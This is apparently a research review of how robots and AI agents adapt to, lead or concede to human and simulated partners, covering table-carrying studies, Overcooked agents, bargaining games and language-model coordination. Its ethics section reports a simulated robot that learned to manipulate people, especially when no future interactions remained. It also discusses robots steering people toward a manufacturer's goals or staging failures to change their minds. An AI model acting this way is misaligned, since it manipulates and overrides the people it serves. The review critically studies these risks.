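Agmon and colleagues tested REACT on 10 million randomly generated games with four agents. In some tests, the teammate whose type was uncertain could never take one of its three actions. When the agent wrongly assumed this teammate could take all three, the team missed its best sustainable outcome in 58,990 games. When the agent used REACT and began with equal probabilities for four types, the number fell to 16,829. Both figures are below 1% of the games, and the researchers warn that random games may not resemble the ones agents meet in practice.

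REACT needs a full list of the types a teammate might be. It also ranks any lasting gain above any one-off loss, which makes sense in a game with no end, but the break-even formula shows that the loss can outweigh the gain when only four rounds are left.

### Planning with a belief about α

When a robot and a person carry a table together, the robot has only a few steps to decide whether to lead or yield. Nikolaidis and colleagues have the robot plan with a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a model in which some of the situation is visible and the rest has to be estimated. Here the robot has to estimate only α, the person's willingness to adapt. The planner values each action for its immediate reward and for what the person's response would reveal about α. A push that will probably fail can therefore be worth making if the response helps the robot choose its next action.

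A simplified hand calculation shows when such a robot gives way. Take the rewards used earlier, 20 for the better way out and 15 for the worse, with a tenth lost for each step of delay. The pair have clashed once, and the robot has to choose between pushing clockwise again and yielding. Yielding earns 15. If the robot pushes again, the person switches with probability m, the mean of the robot's belief about α, and the team earns 20. Otherwise the robot yields a step later and the team earns 13.5. Pushing again is better when

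20m + 13.5(1 − m) > 15,

or when m is above 0.23.

For a robot that starts with no idea how adaptable the person is, the mean is 0.25 after one refusal and 0.17 after two, so it pushes again after the first and yields after the second. The second push is only just worth making, with an expected reward of 15.1 against 15. (The calculation ignores the chance that the person switches at the very moment the robot yields.)

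Including the first clash, the whole plan also has an expected reward of about 15.1, hardly more than yielding immediately. But the reward ranges from 18 with a partner who switches at the first opportunity to 10.9 with one who never does. With these rewards, a robot has little to gain by leading if it knows nothing about its partner, but much more if it has good reason to expect a flexible one.

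### What happened when robots led people

The online experiment with 69 people compared three robots: one that plans this way, one that never gave way, and one that learned each person's preference through cross-training, the practice round in which the person and robot swap roles. Nikolaidis and colleagues made the worse plan tempting by starting with the table already turned slightly counter-clockwise, and they excluded anyone who initially preferred to turn it clockwise.

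With the mutually adapting robot, 13 of 23 people (57%) ended up using the better plan, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it amounts to seven people.

The evidence that people mind a robot that never yields is weaker. People trusted the mutually adapting robot more, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty if they trusted both robots equally (p = 0.048). They did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the joint performance or in how well they thought they and the robot had collaborated. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the on-screen task was too short to affect satisfaction. That may be right, but the trust result could easily be a fluke, because it was the only one of three ratings to reach significance, and only just.

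An analysis the researchers added after the experiment fits the idea that yielding preserves trust. Among people who worked with the fixed robot, the less adaptable tended to trust it less, though the correlation (0.45) was not statistically significant. With the mutually adapting robot, the correlation was close to zero.

A robot might also yield now in order to lead later, if yielding earns trust and trust makes people more willing to follow. The repeated-trials study tested this idea with 43 people and found support only for the first step. The 23 people who had held out against the robot trusted it more afterwards (p < 0.001), but only three of them followed it in the second part, and the small overall rise in following was consistent with no change (p = 0.518). On this evidence, yielding can get the job finished and keep the partner's trust, but it can't be relied on to make the partner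 more willing to follow next time.

### When only the robot can move

If a person and a robot carrying a table push in opposite directions, the table does not move, so the robot has to take a stubborn partner into account to finish the job. It does not have to when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, because only the robot's movements affect the world. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, point out that a robot designed only to maximise performance would then ignore the person altogether.

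They therefore added a penalty for disagreement. In their experiment, the arm had to clear two bottles from a table. Reaching the better bottle first earned a reward of 11, reaching the other first earned 10, and each step of clear disagreement with the person subtracted 0.32. The extra reward for the better bottle could therefore outweigh only about three steps of disagreement. The penalty was smaller when the person could not tell which bottle the arm was heading for, so the arm could begin by moving straight ahead, between the two, and watch whether the person kept steering towards their own choice.

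Fifty-one people took part, this time with a real robot arm, and each did the task three times. With the mutually adapting robot, 9 of 16 people (56%) finished the last trial at the bottle the robot preferred, and 12 finished at least one trial there. When the robot just helped people reach the bottle they wanted, only 2 of 17 ever changed their choice. The robot's behaviour therefore probably caused most of the switching, and only one person who switched gave an unrelated reason.

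The trust results were clearer than in the table study. People trusted the mutually adapting robot more than one that always went to its own preferred bottle (p = 0.010) and thought it a better collaborator (p = 0.017). It did not differ significantly on either measure from the robot that always followed them. However, the researchers describe warning people in only the two adaptive conditions that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. People who worked with the robot that never gave way apparently had no such warning, so it may have seemed less trustworthy partly because its behaviour surprised them.

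The size of the penalty determines how much the person's wishes count. With no penalty, the robot always goes to its own preferred bottle. If the penalty is high enough, it yields at the first sign of resistance. The task doesn't determine the right value, so the designer has to choose how much disagreement a slightly better result is worth.

### The objection to steering willing partners

A robot that leads overrides what a person wanted to do, and it succeeds best with the people who are most willing to accommodate it. Leading also assumes that the robot's goal is better. In these experiments it was, because the researchers had set them up that way. In the bottle task, they asked each person which bottle they wanted first, then made the other one the robot's goal. The results show that people can be led away from their first choice, but not that anyone was better off as a result.

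Nikolaidis and colleagues defend leading because robots increasingly have information people lack. A person new to the robot arm may choose a grip that will slip, or stack something heavy on something fragile, and a robot that always obeys would help them do it. In their summary of this research, they say the robot should stop maximising the person's reward and maximise its own. As a safeguard, their robot gives way to anyone who insists. They also had practical reasons to let the robot yield. In their study of robots that speak, they report that several people in pilot tests wanted to impose their own preferences, and that people lost trust in a robot that did not adapt and were reluctant to work with it again.

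This is a good defence when the robot does know better, as when a sensor needs to face the door. It is harder to apply to some other uses that Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest, such as a home robot that nudges someone to take more breaks or sleep more. The person may have good reasons for staying up late, and the robot can't determine from sensor readings whether its goal is better than theirs.

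The robot can also be wrong about which plan is better. Suppose, with the table-carrying rewards, that the robot is certain the person will switch after one clash, but assigns only probability q to its own plan being the better one. Leading earns 0.9 × (20q + 15(1 − q)) on average, and yielding immediately earns 15q + 20(1 − q). Leading is better only if q is above 0.68, so the robot should be more than two-thirds sure of its plan before it pushes, even with a perfectly flexible partner. The planning model leaves out this uncertainty, so a robot using it learns only about the person's adaptability from a refusal and never considers that its own plan might be wrong.

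The safeguard protects people unequally when the robot is wrong. Someone who notices a loose floorboard and keeps pushing counter-clockwise will eventually get the robot to give way, but someone who assumes the robot has a reason for its choice will follow it onto the bad board. Even insisting does not always work. In the bottle simulations, some stubborn users began by steering straight ahead, and by the time the robot had worked out that they were stubborn, it was so close to its preferred bottle that it carried on.

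High trust ratings do not answer the objection. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots and informed consent, argues that people may willingly hand their decisions to a robot out of trust and convenience, sometimes without being aware of it. That is a reason to expect good ratings even where people have lost some control. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) goes further and argues that manipulation works through engagement, acceptance and adoption, so these are not neutral measures of a system optimised for them. A high rating for the bottle robot shows that people did not much mind being led, but it can't show whether they would have agreed to it had they understood what the robot was doing.

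Whether a robot should lead also depends on whose goal it is pursuing. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which draws on a literature review and focus groups, reports a common worry that robots will steer people towards whatever serves the company that made them. The worry is greatest about people who may not notice the influence, such as children and some elderly people. The planning model does not distinguish a goal chosen for the manufacturer's benefit from one chosen for the user's, because it represents both only as numbers in the robot's reward.

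Rewarding a robot for being trusted does not reliably prevent manipulation. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulates a robot that makes recommendations to a person and plans around how much that person trusts it. Under one model of how people respond to advice they distrust, the robot manipulated the person and sought to be distrusted. Adding a reward for trust corrected this in most situations where several rounds remained, but the robot still manipulated the person when only one interaction was left, because it would not need the person's trust later.

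A robot could reduce the problem by giving people the information they need to judge its plan. The spoken command that everyone followed in the table task gave no reason, and several people supplied their own, such as that the robot "wanted to see the doorway". The robot's claim to know the best way also gave people nothing to check. In a follow-up with 52 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues made the claim more assertive by dropping the words "I think". This made no significant difference to how many people adopted the robot's plan (90%, against 79% before), and several still did not believe the claim.

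Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest two more informative approaches. The robot could say that its camera cannot see the door from the other side, a message they had not yet tested. Or it could let people see the problem for themselves. In another of their experiments, in which a person and a robot repeatedly cleared a table, the robot deliberately failed early on so that the person could see what it could and could not do. Seeing this gives people a reason to change plan, but staging a failure to change their mind is also a way of steering them. Both methods take time, which a robot can make up more easily over a long partnership than in a single trip through a door.

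## Training agents to work with unfamiliar partners

The table-carrying robot uses a hand-built model with two plans and one unknown, the person's adaptability (α). When a task has many possible plans, nobody can write down every way a partner might behave, so researchers in ad hoc teamwork usually have the agent practise with simulated partners and learn how to respond to them.

Training an agent only with copies of itself, called self-play, does not prepare it to work with other partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. In each round, one player, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and the other, Bob, guesses the number from the letter. Two agents that train together settle on a private code, such as A for 1 and B for 2. A Bob from another pair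 has learned a different code, so he guesses wrong with this Alice even though he plays perfectly with his own.

Researchers usually train the agent with a varied pool of partners. *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that draws teammates from the pool, has the agent play with them, stores what happened, and adjusts the agent's policy to earn a higher reward. Researchers then test the agent with partners from outside the pool, which is called zero-shot coordination if the agent has had no practice with them. The term overlaps heavily with ad hoc teamwork, but Tisnikar and colleagues point out that research on zero-shot coordination assumes both partners have the same, known reward.

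To vary the pool of training partners, researchers can train pairs of agents from different random starting points and keep half-trained versions as less skilled partners. They can also give each partner extra rewards that encourage odd habits. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* trained 24 partners for a cooking game, each with its own mix of rewards and penalties for jobs such as washing plates or grilling meat.

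### Three ways to use the pool

In the oldest of the three designs, the agent estimates how likely it is to be working with each known type of partner. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate best response for each team the agent might join, and a classifier that estimates the probability of each team from what the agent has seen so far. The agent then mixes the best responses according to those probabilities. If the classifier assigns 70% to a team where the agent should go left and 30% to one where it should go right, the agent goes left 70% of the time.

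Ribeiro and colleagues tested their agent in teams chasing targets on a grid, where it could see only nearby squares. Each team followed one of three hand-written strategies, such as heading for the nearest target and ignoring obstacles. They deliberately left entirely new teammates out of the tests. Their mixing rule also doesn't account for how serious each mistake would be, whereas the robot in the table task weighed the possible loss from a failed push against the possible gain.

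The second design trains one general policy on the whole pool. It doesn't require a list of partner types, and in principle the policy can learn to respond to a partner's behaviour. The third design also gives the policy a description of the current partner, which the agent learns from recordings of play and updates during the game.

### How a general policy becomes a compromise

The signalling game shows what can go wrong with a general policy. In each of its 16 rounds, Bob earns 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if he passes. He then learns the true number.

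Suppose Alice is equally likely to use any of the 24 possible codes. If Bob always reads the letters the same way, it is right one time in four and loses half a point per round on average. The best fixed policy is therefore to pass every time, which earns 0 with every partner. A Bob that knew the code would earn 16.

A Bob that remembers earlier rounds can do much better. It can pass the first time it sees each of three letters, learn what they mean, and work out the fourth by elimination, which earns about 13 points with any partner. But training may never produce this strategy. A Bob that always passes loses points if it starts guessing before it has learned to remember, so it has to learn both at once to improve. Ni and colleagues call such a fixed policy a local optimum, meaning that small changes only make it worse.

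Researchers compared a general policy with an agent that first identifies its partner's strategy. The two did about equally well with a small pool of partners, but the general policy fell behind as the pool grew.

Chan and colleagues argue that the objective is the problem, because training a policy to maximise a single expected reward often collapses it into one dominant behaviour. A footballer, for example, needs to be able to pass or shoot depending on their teammates. The researchers' alternative can represent several good actions at once, and it improved results by an average of 35% across three test environments. In the signalling game, though, the Bob that adapts also has the highest expected reward, so the objective already favours the right policy and the difficulty is finding it in training.

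### Choosing among specialists

Ni and colleagues avoid the compromise by training several specialists. They test how well the partners in the pool play with one another, group those that play well together, and train one specialist as the best response to each group. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, ten partners fell into three groups.

The agent chooses a specialist during play by using networks that predict the partner's next job, such as fetching an onion. Each group has its own network, and a general network is trained on all the groups. The agent finds the group whose network makes predictions closest to the general network's and uses that group's specialist. Ni and colleagues describe this as theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend, though their networks cover only intentions. At the start of a game, the agent has no information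 about its partner, so it picks a specialist at random.

Ni and colleagues tested the method in seven kitchens, where two cooks make and serve onion soup, with ten partners the agent had not met. The agent with specialists matched or beat a single general policy in six kitchens when it could see everything, and in all seven when its view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, they varied the training pool from 5 to 75 partners. Both agents improved as the pool grew, but the one with specialists improved more. They did not test either agent with people.

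### Learning a description of the partner

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes a method that learns categories of partners from how they play. A network learns to compress a stretch of a partner's play into eight numbers and to predict from them what the partner does next. Similar ways of playing produce similar numbers, which an algorithm sorts into clusters. The network then generates new training partners from each cluster, and the agent practises with them, knowing which cluster each came from.

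With a new partner, the agent has to work out for itself which cluster the partner belongs to. It uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action and gives more weight to clusters that predict well. At every step, it also redistributes 40% of the total weight equally among all the clusters. With eleven clusters, none can fall below 3.6%, so the agent can quickly return to one it had nearly ruled out. In one test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the game. A version of the agent without this redistribution kept its old belief and scored lower in the second half.

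The researchers also compared the agent with a general policy trained on the same pool of 24 partners. The table gives average scores with 12 new partners in four kitchens.

| Kitchen | Agent with learned strategies | General policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 842 | 470 |
| **Hallway** | 643 | 454 |
| **Ring** | 648 | 640 |
| **Forced coordination** | 57 | 79 |

The new agent did much better in two kitchens, about the same in one, and worse in the last, where the layout sharply divides the work between the cooks. The researchers suspect that many of the generated partners were too unskilled to do their share there, which left the agent with few rewards to learn from. A more varied pool of partners can therefore make training worse if some of them are too unskilled.

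The number of clusters also matters. In a separate test, the agent scored 866 with eleven clusters and 651 with only one, which gives it no information about the partner. But it scored 649 with sixteen and 620 with four, so sorting partners into a poor set of categories may be no better than not sorting them.

The researchers then recruited 119 people to each play three four-minute games with different agents. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two. People also trusted it more than the general policy and found working with it more fluent. This is better evidence than a test with simulated partners, because none of the agents had trained on human play.

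In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train an agent to estimate where a partner is when it can't see them, and what they will probably do. With 12 new partners, the agent scored 249 in an open kitchen, against 166 for the best of six other methods. In the forced-coordination kitchen it scored 25 against 24, a difference well within the margin of error.

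### Estimating what a partner can do

Tisnikar and colleagues do not use a training pool. Their robot estimates a list of its partner's abilities and uses it to plan who should do what in the next task, even if that task is new.

In a simulated household, the partner could correct the robot whenever its choice conflicted with the partner's plan. At first the partner corrected about 75% of the robot's actions. After several tasks, the rate fell below 5% for a partner with few abilities and below 30% for one with many. Some of the remaining corrections were only about the order of jobs. There are also more ways to divide the work with an able partner, which probably makes that partner's choices harder to predict.

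This problem was clearer in the cooking game. The robot learned to stop giving simulated partners jobs they could not do, but for two of the three types of partner the number of corrections hardly changed. Several good plans remained, and the robot could not tell from a list of abilities which one the partner preferred.

The test with people was also limited. The participants played with a different assistant that followed a fixed policy, and Tisnikar and colleagues applied their method to the recordings afterwards. The results show how well the method estimates people's abilities, but not whether people would work better with a robot that used the estimates.

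### What frozen partners cannot teach

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) points out that most simulated teammates in this field follow either simple hand-written rules or "frozen" policies, which were trained but no longer change. A frozen partner can still be flexible, because a fixed rule can include switching plans after a disagreement, as the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model does. But a frozen partner does not learn from the agent, and a pool of partners contains flexible ones only if someone includes them.

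Few of these studies trained agents with partners who adapt. Ni and colleagues trained and tested with frozen partners. The generated partners in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* each keep one strategy for a whole game. The halfway change of partner was scheduled and did not depend on what the agent did. Tisnikar and colleagues' simulated partners correct the robot but do not learn from it, and Ribeiro and colleagues used hand-written strategies. Biswas and colleagues are an exception, since they trained their cooking agents with partners who adapt.

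Suppose an agent practises the table task only with rigid partners. Pushing against them never works, so it learns to follow them immediately, which earns 15 when they turn counter-clockwise. If the test partners are also rigid, the agent appears to perform perfectly. With a flexible partner it still earns 15, but it could have earned 18 by leading. Neither training nor testing reveals this loss, because both use only rigid partners.

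Such an agent also has no chance to learn that giving way can teach people to hold out, or that two partners who both give way may keep swapping plans. The agent with learned strategies can follow a partner who changes strategy, but it couldn't learn how to cause a change because no training partner changed strategy in response to its actions.

Frozen partners can also mislead designers about how much an agent should remember. Ni and colleagues varied how many recent steps their agent used to choose a specialist, from 1 to 400, and longer memories generally scored better. They note that a shorter memory would help the agent keep up with a partner who changes strategy, but they did not test such a partner. A designer who relied on these results might choose a memory too long to work well with flexible partners.

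People do learn and adapt during a game, so the study with 119 participants included flexible partners. But the researchers did not sort people by how much they adapted. The agent's higher scores could have come from the agent adjusting to people, from people finding it easier to adjust to, or both.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models can talk to a new partner, which ought to make coordination easier. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 models on a set of small mazes. Two models each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on every move but could communicate however they liked. A pair scored 1 for reaching the goal, and less the further from it they stopped.

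Davidson and colleagues first gave each model both incomplete maps and had it solve the maze alone. They then paired it with a copy of itself. Almost every model did worse in the pair, including many that solved mazes well alone. In one failure, a model gave coordinates with the row first and its copy read them with the column first, which shows that even identical models can start with different conventions if neither states them.

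When Davidson and colleagues paired different models, the results depended on which one spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In their example, o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating the starting position and asking for the missing information. When the weaker model opened, o3 partly copied its looser style, even though o3's own style worked better, and planned only the next few moves.

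A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker models, even though o3 took no further part. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the weaker models had been talking. This suggests the best time to lead is before the partners have settled into a way of working.

Skill did not fully explain which pairs did well. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Grok 3 mini kept its scores high with weaker partners, partly because it challenged their mistakes instead of deferring. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models work together.

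### Deciding whether to cooperate at all

The methods so far assume that the partners want the same thing. Taylor-Davies and colleagues drop that assumption. In one of their games, two agents move around a grid, and each values only some of the corners. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a corner it values, but only if the other agent goes there too. It can get 0.2 without the other agent by going to the centre. An agent that reaches a corner or the centre cannot move again.

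An agent should therefore head for a corner it values only if the probability that its partner will join it there is above 0.2. If the partner values none of the same corners, waiting at one the agent values earns nothing, however well the agent can adapt to the partner's style. Even a partner who is flexible about how to do a shared job may have no reason to do this one.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested agents with partners who shared all, some or none of their goals. With partners who shared none, an agent trained with a standard learning method chose the right square less than 30% of the time. It usually went to a corner and waited for its partner, who did not come.

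The researchers' own method, GRILL, learns which goal to pursue separately from how to reach it. In a harder fruit-collecting game, it chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, whether or not the partner shared them. But it pursued joint goals less often than it should have when the partner would have helped.

The agents could also see a signal of what their partner wanted, with varying amounts of noise. Adding a component that predicts the partner's actions helped most when the agents had no better way to find out what the partner wanted. In the fruit game, it raised GRILL's average reward by 5.5% when the signal was clear, 95% when it was very noisy, and 143% when there was no signal.

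### What an average score hides

Suppose nine in ten of a robot's partners will switch to its plan as soon as they see it, and one in ten never will. All of them start by turning the table counter-clockwise. The rewards and the penalty for delay are the same as before.

| Robot's policy | Flexible partner | Rigid partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always leads** | 18 | 0 | 16.2 |
| **Always yields** | 15 | 15 | 15 |
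| **Leads until one refusal, then yields** | 18 | 12.2 | 17.4 |

The robot that always leads does better on average than the one that always yields, but with one partner in ten it never gets the table out of the room. The robot that gives way after one refusal has the best average, but rigid partners still do better with the robot that always yields. A designer who saw only the averages in the last column would not know that they had to choose which kind of partner to favor, or that they could train for the worst-served group instead of the average.

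The same thing can happen with averages over tasks. In another comparison, the agent with learned strategies averaged 606 across kitchens and the general policy averaged 344. These averages don't show the result for the forced-coordination kitchen, where the general policy had done better in the main test. Scores there were about a tenth as large as elsewhere, so even a big proportional loss would barely change the average.

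The studies differ in how much they reveal about individual partners.

| Study | Partners in the main tests | How results are broken down |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | 10 new simulated partners | By kitchen, averaged over partners |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 12 new simulated partners, and people | By kitchen for simulated partners, averaged over partners |
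| Yang and colleagues | 12 new simulated partners | By kitchen, averaged over partners |
| Tisnikar and colleagues | Simulated partners and recordings of people | By the partner's abilities |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | Simulated partners | By how far goals overlap |
| Davidson and colleagues | Other language models | By pair of models |

None of them breaks down its results by how adaptable the partner is. To do that, researchers could build simulated partners with known values of α, include some at 0 and some at 1 in both training and testing, and report a separate score for each.

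## How rigid partners gain when interests conflict

When interests conflict, an agent that always chooses its best response lets a rigid partner gain at the agent's expense.

### Why a best-responding agent loses at chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* uses a version with the payoffs below. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

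| | Partner gives way | Partner insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives way** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Agent insists** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. If the partner always insists, the agent's best response is to give way, which earns it 1.5 instead of 1 and gives the partner 3.5.

Yielding is the right response to a partner who would insist regardless. But a best-responding agent treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the partner may be insisting because the agent yields. Like the robot in the hallway study, an agent that yields to everyone gives its flexible partners a reason to hold firm.

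Rigidity benefits only partners who always insist. A partner who always gives way gets 1.5 from the same agent, because the agent's best response is to insist.

Littman and Stone tested this with two simple learners. Each kept a running estimate of what its actions earned and usually chose the better one, but picked at random in a tenth of rounds to keep exploring. One learner had no memory of earlier rounds, and the other remembered its own last action. The researchers paired them with two strategies that take advantage of a partner who learns:

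- **Bully** works out which single action would earn it the most if the other player best-responded, then repeats that action forever. In chicken, it always insists.
- **Godfather** looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security level, which is the most a player can guarantee themselves whatever the other does. In chicken, the security level is 1.5 and the pair is for both to give way. Godfather starts by giving way, and does so again after every round in which its partner gave way. After a round in which the partner insisted, it insists, which limits the partner to 1.5 at most.

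Each pair played 30,000 rounds. The table gives the average payoff over the last 5,000 for the player named on the left, not the learner it faced.

| Player | Against the learner with no memory | Against the learner that remembers its last action |
|---|---|---|
| **Bully** | 3.375 | 3.374 |
| **Godfather** | 2.849 | 2.948 |
| **Learner with no memory** | 2.452 | 2.391 |
| **Learner that remembers** | 2.535 | 2.868 |

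The learners' scores against Bully can be calculated from how often they explored. A learner that has settled on giving way still insists by accident in 5% of rounds, so Bully earns 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375, as in the table, and the learner earns 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.475. By the same calculation, the learner that remembers earns about 2.95 against Godfather. When this learner faces Bully instead of Godfather, its partner earns 0.43 more per round and the learner earns about 1.47 less.

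The Bully strategy depends on a partner who adapts. Two Bullies would clash in every round and earn 1 each, while two Godfathers would earn 3 each. Littman and Stone point out that in chicken "there is an incentive to act stupid", because an opponent eventually gives way once convinced that the player will always insist. A partner who really can't change gets the same advantage without intending to.

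### What a committed player can secure

Bully's success does not depend on the details of these learners. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a committed player who repeatedly plays the same two-player game against a learner. The learner has "no regret", meaning that in the long run it does about as well per round as if it had played the best single action throughout. Many standard learning methods have this property.

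The benchmark for the committed player is the Stackelberg value, V. This is the most a player can get by announcing a strategy in advance, possibly a random mix of actions, and letting the other player best-respond to it. Deng and colleagues proved that for any small ε, the committed player can secure a total of at least

(V − ε)T − o(T),

where o(T) is a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game gets longer. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some other action or mix of actions always matches or beats. The committed player can then adjust its strategy slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. A learner with no regret can only rarely choose anything else.

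*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) notes that the committed player need only repeat one fixed strategy every round, without reacting to the learner. In chicken, V is 3.5 and the fixed strategy is to insist, which Bully already does.

A learner that gets 1.5 a round from Bully has no regret in this technical sense, because nothing would have scored higher against the moves Bully made. The definition holds the partner's moves fixed, so it leaves out what the learner might have gained by getting the partner to behave differently.

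Deng and colleagues also showed that the committed player can't beat V by more than a negligible amount per round if the payoffs always add up to the same total, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. A learner meets that standard if it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with some other action.

Otherwise the learner may lose even more. Deng and colleagues give an example with three actions and a learner that plays whichever action has earned the most in total so far. V is 0 in this game, but the committed player can average about 1 a round by playing one action for the first half and another for the second. In the second half, the learner's best reply would earn it 1 a round. But that reply would have lost 1 a round throughout the first half, so its total stays below zero almost until the end. The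 learner instead chooses an action that earns it nothing and gives the committed player 2 a round. The committed player gains by switching at a planned moment, which works because the learner weighs old evidence as heavily as new.

These results are for a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the committed player gets less than the Stackelberg value.

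### When slower groups get the larger share

A partner can sometimes gain by changing more slowly than the other side, without being completely rigid. Biologists call this the Red King effect. They found that when two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly can end up with the larger share of the benefits. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) describes a cultural version, in which one group of people adapts faster simply because it is smaller.

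In Bruner's main model, two people divide 10 units. Each demands 4, 5 or 6, and each gets what they demanded if the demands add up to 10 or less. Otherwise both get nothing. Each person can see which group the other belongs to and can treat the groups differently.

Minority members mostly meet majority members, so they quickly learn how to deal with them. Majority members rarely meet the minority and learn more slowly. While the majority's demands are still mixed, the minority's safest choice is to ask for 4. If demands of 4, 5 and 6 are equally common, asking for 4 always earns 4, while asking for 5 earns 3.3 on average and asking for 6 earns 2. Once the minority has settled on 4, the majority gradually learns to demand 6. After that, nobody can gain by changing only their own demand.

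Bruner simulated this with a model in which strategies spread if they earn more than the group's average. With groups of equal size, nearly 60% of simulations ended in an equal split, and each group came out ahead in half of the rest. When the minority made up 1% of the population, the majority got the larger share in about 62% of simulations and the minority in less than 7%. The groups differed only in size, and the model included no prejudice.

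O'Connor (2017) found the same pattern in a different kind of model in *The Cultural Red King Effect*. Her populations had 10 to 100 members, who each chose a best response to the encounters they remembered. With some settings, the larger group was almost certain to end up with more.

The effect can also reverse, depending on whether a fast learner does better at first by asking for little or for a lot. O'Connor varied the low and high demands, keeping their sum at 10. The majority gained when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5. The minority gained when it was 1 or 2, though less strongly because most simulations ended in an equal split. A rough calculation also puts the turning point between 2 and 3. Against an even mix of demands, a low demand of L earns L and the high demand earns (10 − L)/3, so asking for little is better only when L is above 2.5.

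Bruner found another reversal in a game where two people want to meet but prefer different places. A minority of 5% got its preferred place in over 64% of simulations. The table-carrying game has the same structure when the robot and the person prefer different directions. If a fast learner's partner is equally likely to turn either way, the learner expects a payoff of 10 from its own preferred direction and 7.5 from the other, so it starts by insisting on its own. A partner who changes slowly may lose this game, though one who never changes still wins it.

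In Chicken, the learner's better starting move depends on how bad a clash is. With the payoffs above, a learner whose partner gives way half the time expects 2.25 from either action. If clashes are worse than this, the learner does better to start by giving way, and if they are milder, it does better to start by insisting. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) reports a similar pattern for games of this type, with majorities gaining when conflict is high and minorities gaining when it is low.

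The effect also depends on how people learn. Bruner found no effect in a standard best-response model, because the same fraction of each group reconsiders its behaviour in every round and neither group adapts faster. O'Connor's agents also best-respond, but they learn only from their own encounters, so the minority learns faster and the effect reappears.

Several realistic additions to O'Connor's model increased the majority's advantage. One was caution about risk, which makes a small but certain share more attractive. Another was a tendency to demand more from an unfamiliar group. With a majority of 90% and a low demand of 3, that tendency raised the majority's chance of getting the larger share from 20% to about 85%.

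Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people in 14 sessions. In each session, they put six people in the majority and two in the minority, without telling anyone there were groups. People played only against members of the other group, for real money. Minority members played all 100 rounds, while majority members played about 33 each. Everyone could demand either 4 or 6 out of 10.

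In the first 20 rounds, the two groups made low demands about equally often. In the last 20, the minority made low demands 69% of the time and the majority 50% (p = 0.04). The gap grew with experience, as the theory predicts.

The evidence is still thin. The minority made more low demands in 9 of the 14 sessions, and chance alone would produce at least 9 about one time in five. The average gap is statistically significant, but that result depends on a few sessions with very large gaps. Mohseni and colleagues calculate that a study of this size would miss an effect as large as theirs 42% of the time, and they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

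The experimenters also removed the option of demanding 5, because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to equal splits. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that the faster learners settle for less when they can only agree on an unequal split, but it can't show how often people would choose an unequal split if an equal one were available.

Bruner and O'Connor modelled groups of people, but the mechanism requires only that one side adapt faster than the other. An AI that updates after every encounter is in the same position as the minority when it deals with people whose habits change slowly. If its safest early choice is to ask for little, it may learn to accept little even from people who would have agreed to an equal split.

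### How readily language models concede

Several recent experiments suggest that language models make concessions easily. Most paired models with other models, so they do not measure how much a rigid person would gain.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so trading could benefit everyone. The researchers then repeated the games from the same starting positions with groups of language models and groups of purpose-built statistical agents.

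In games with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gains and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62%, but they traded very differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have earned them little or even lost them money. Other models usually accepted these proposals. The statistical agents asked for more than they offered and were often rejected, yet they captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains across all versions of the game.

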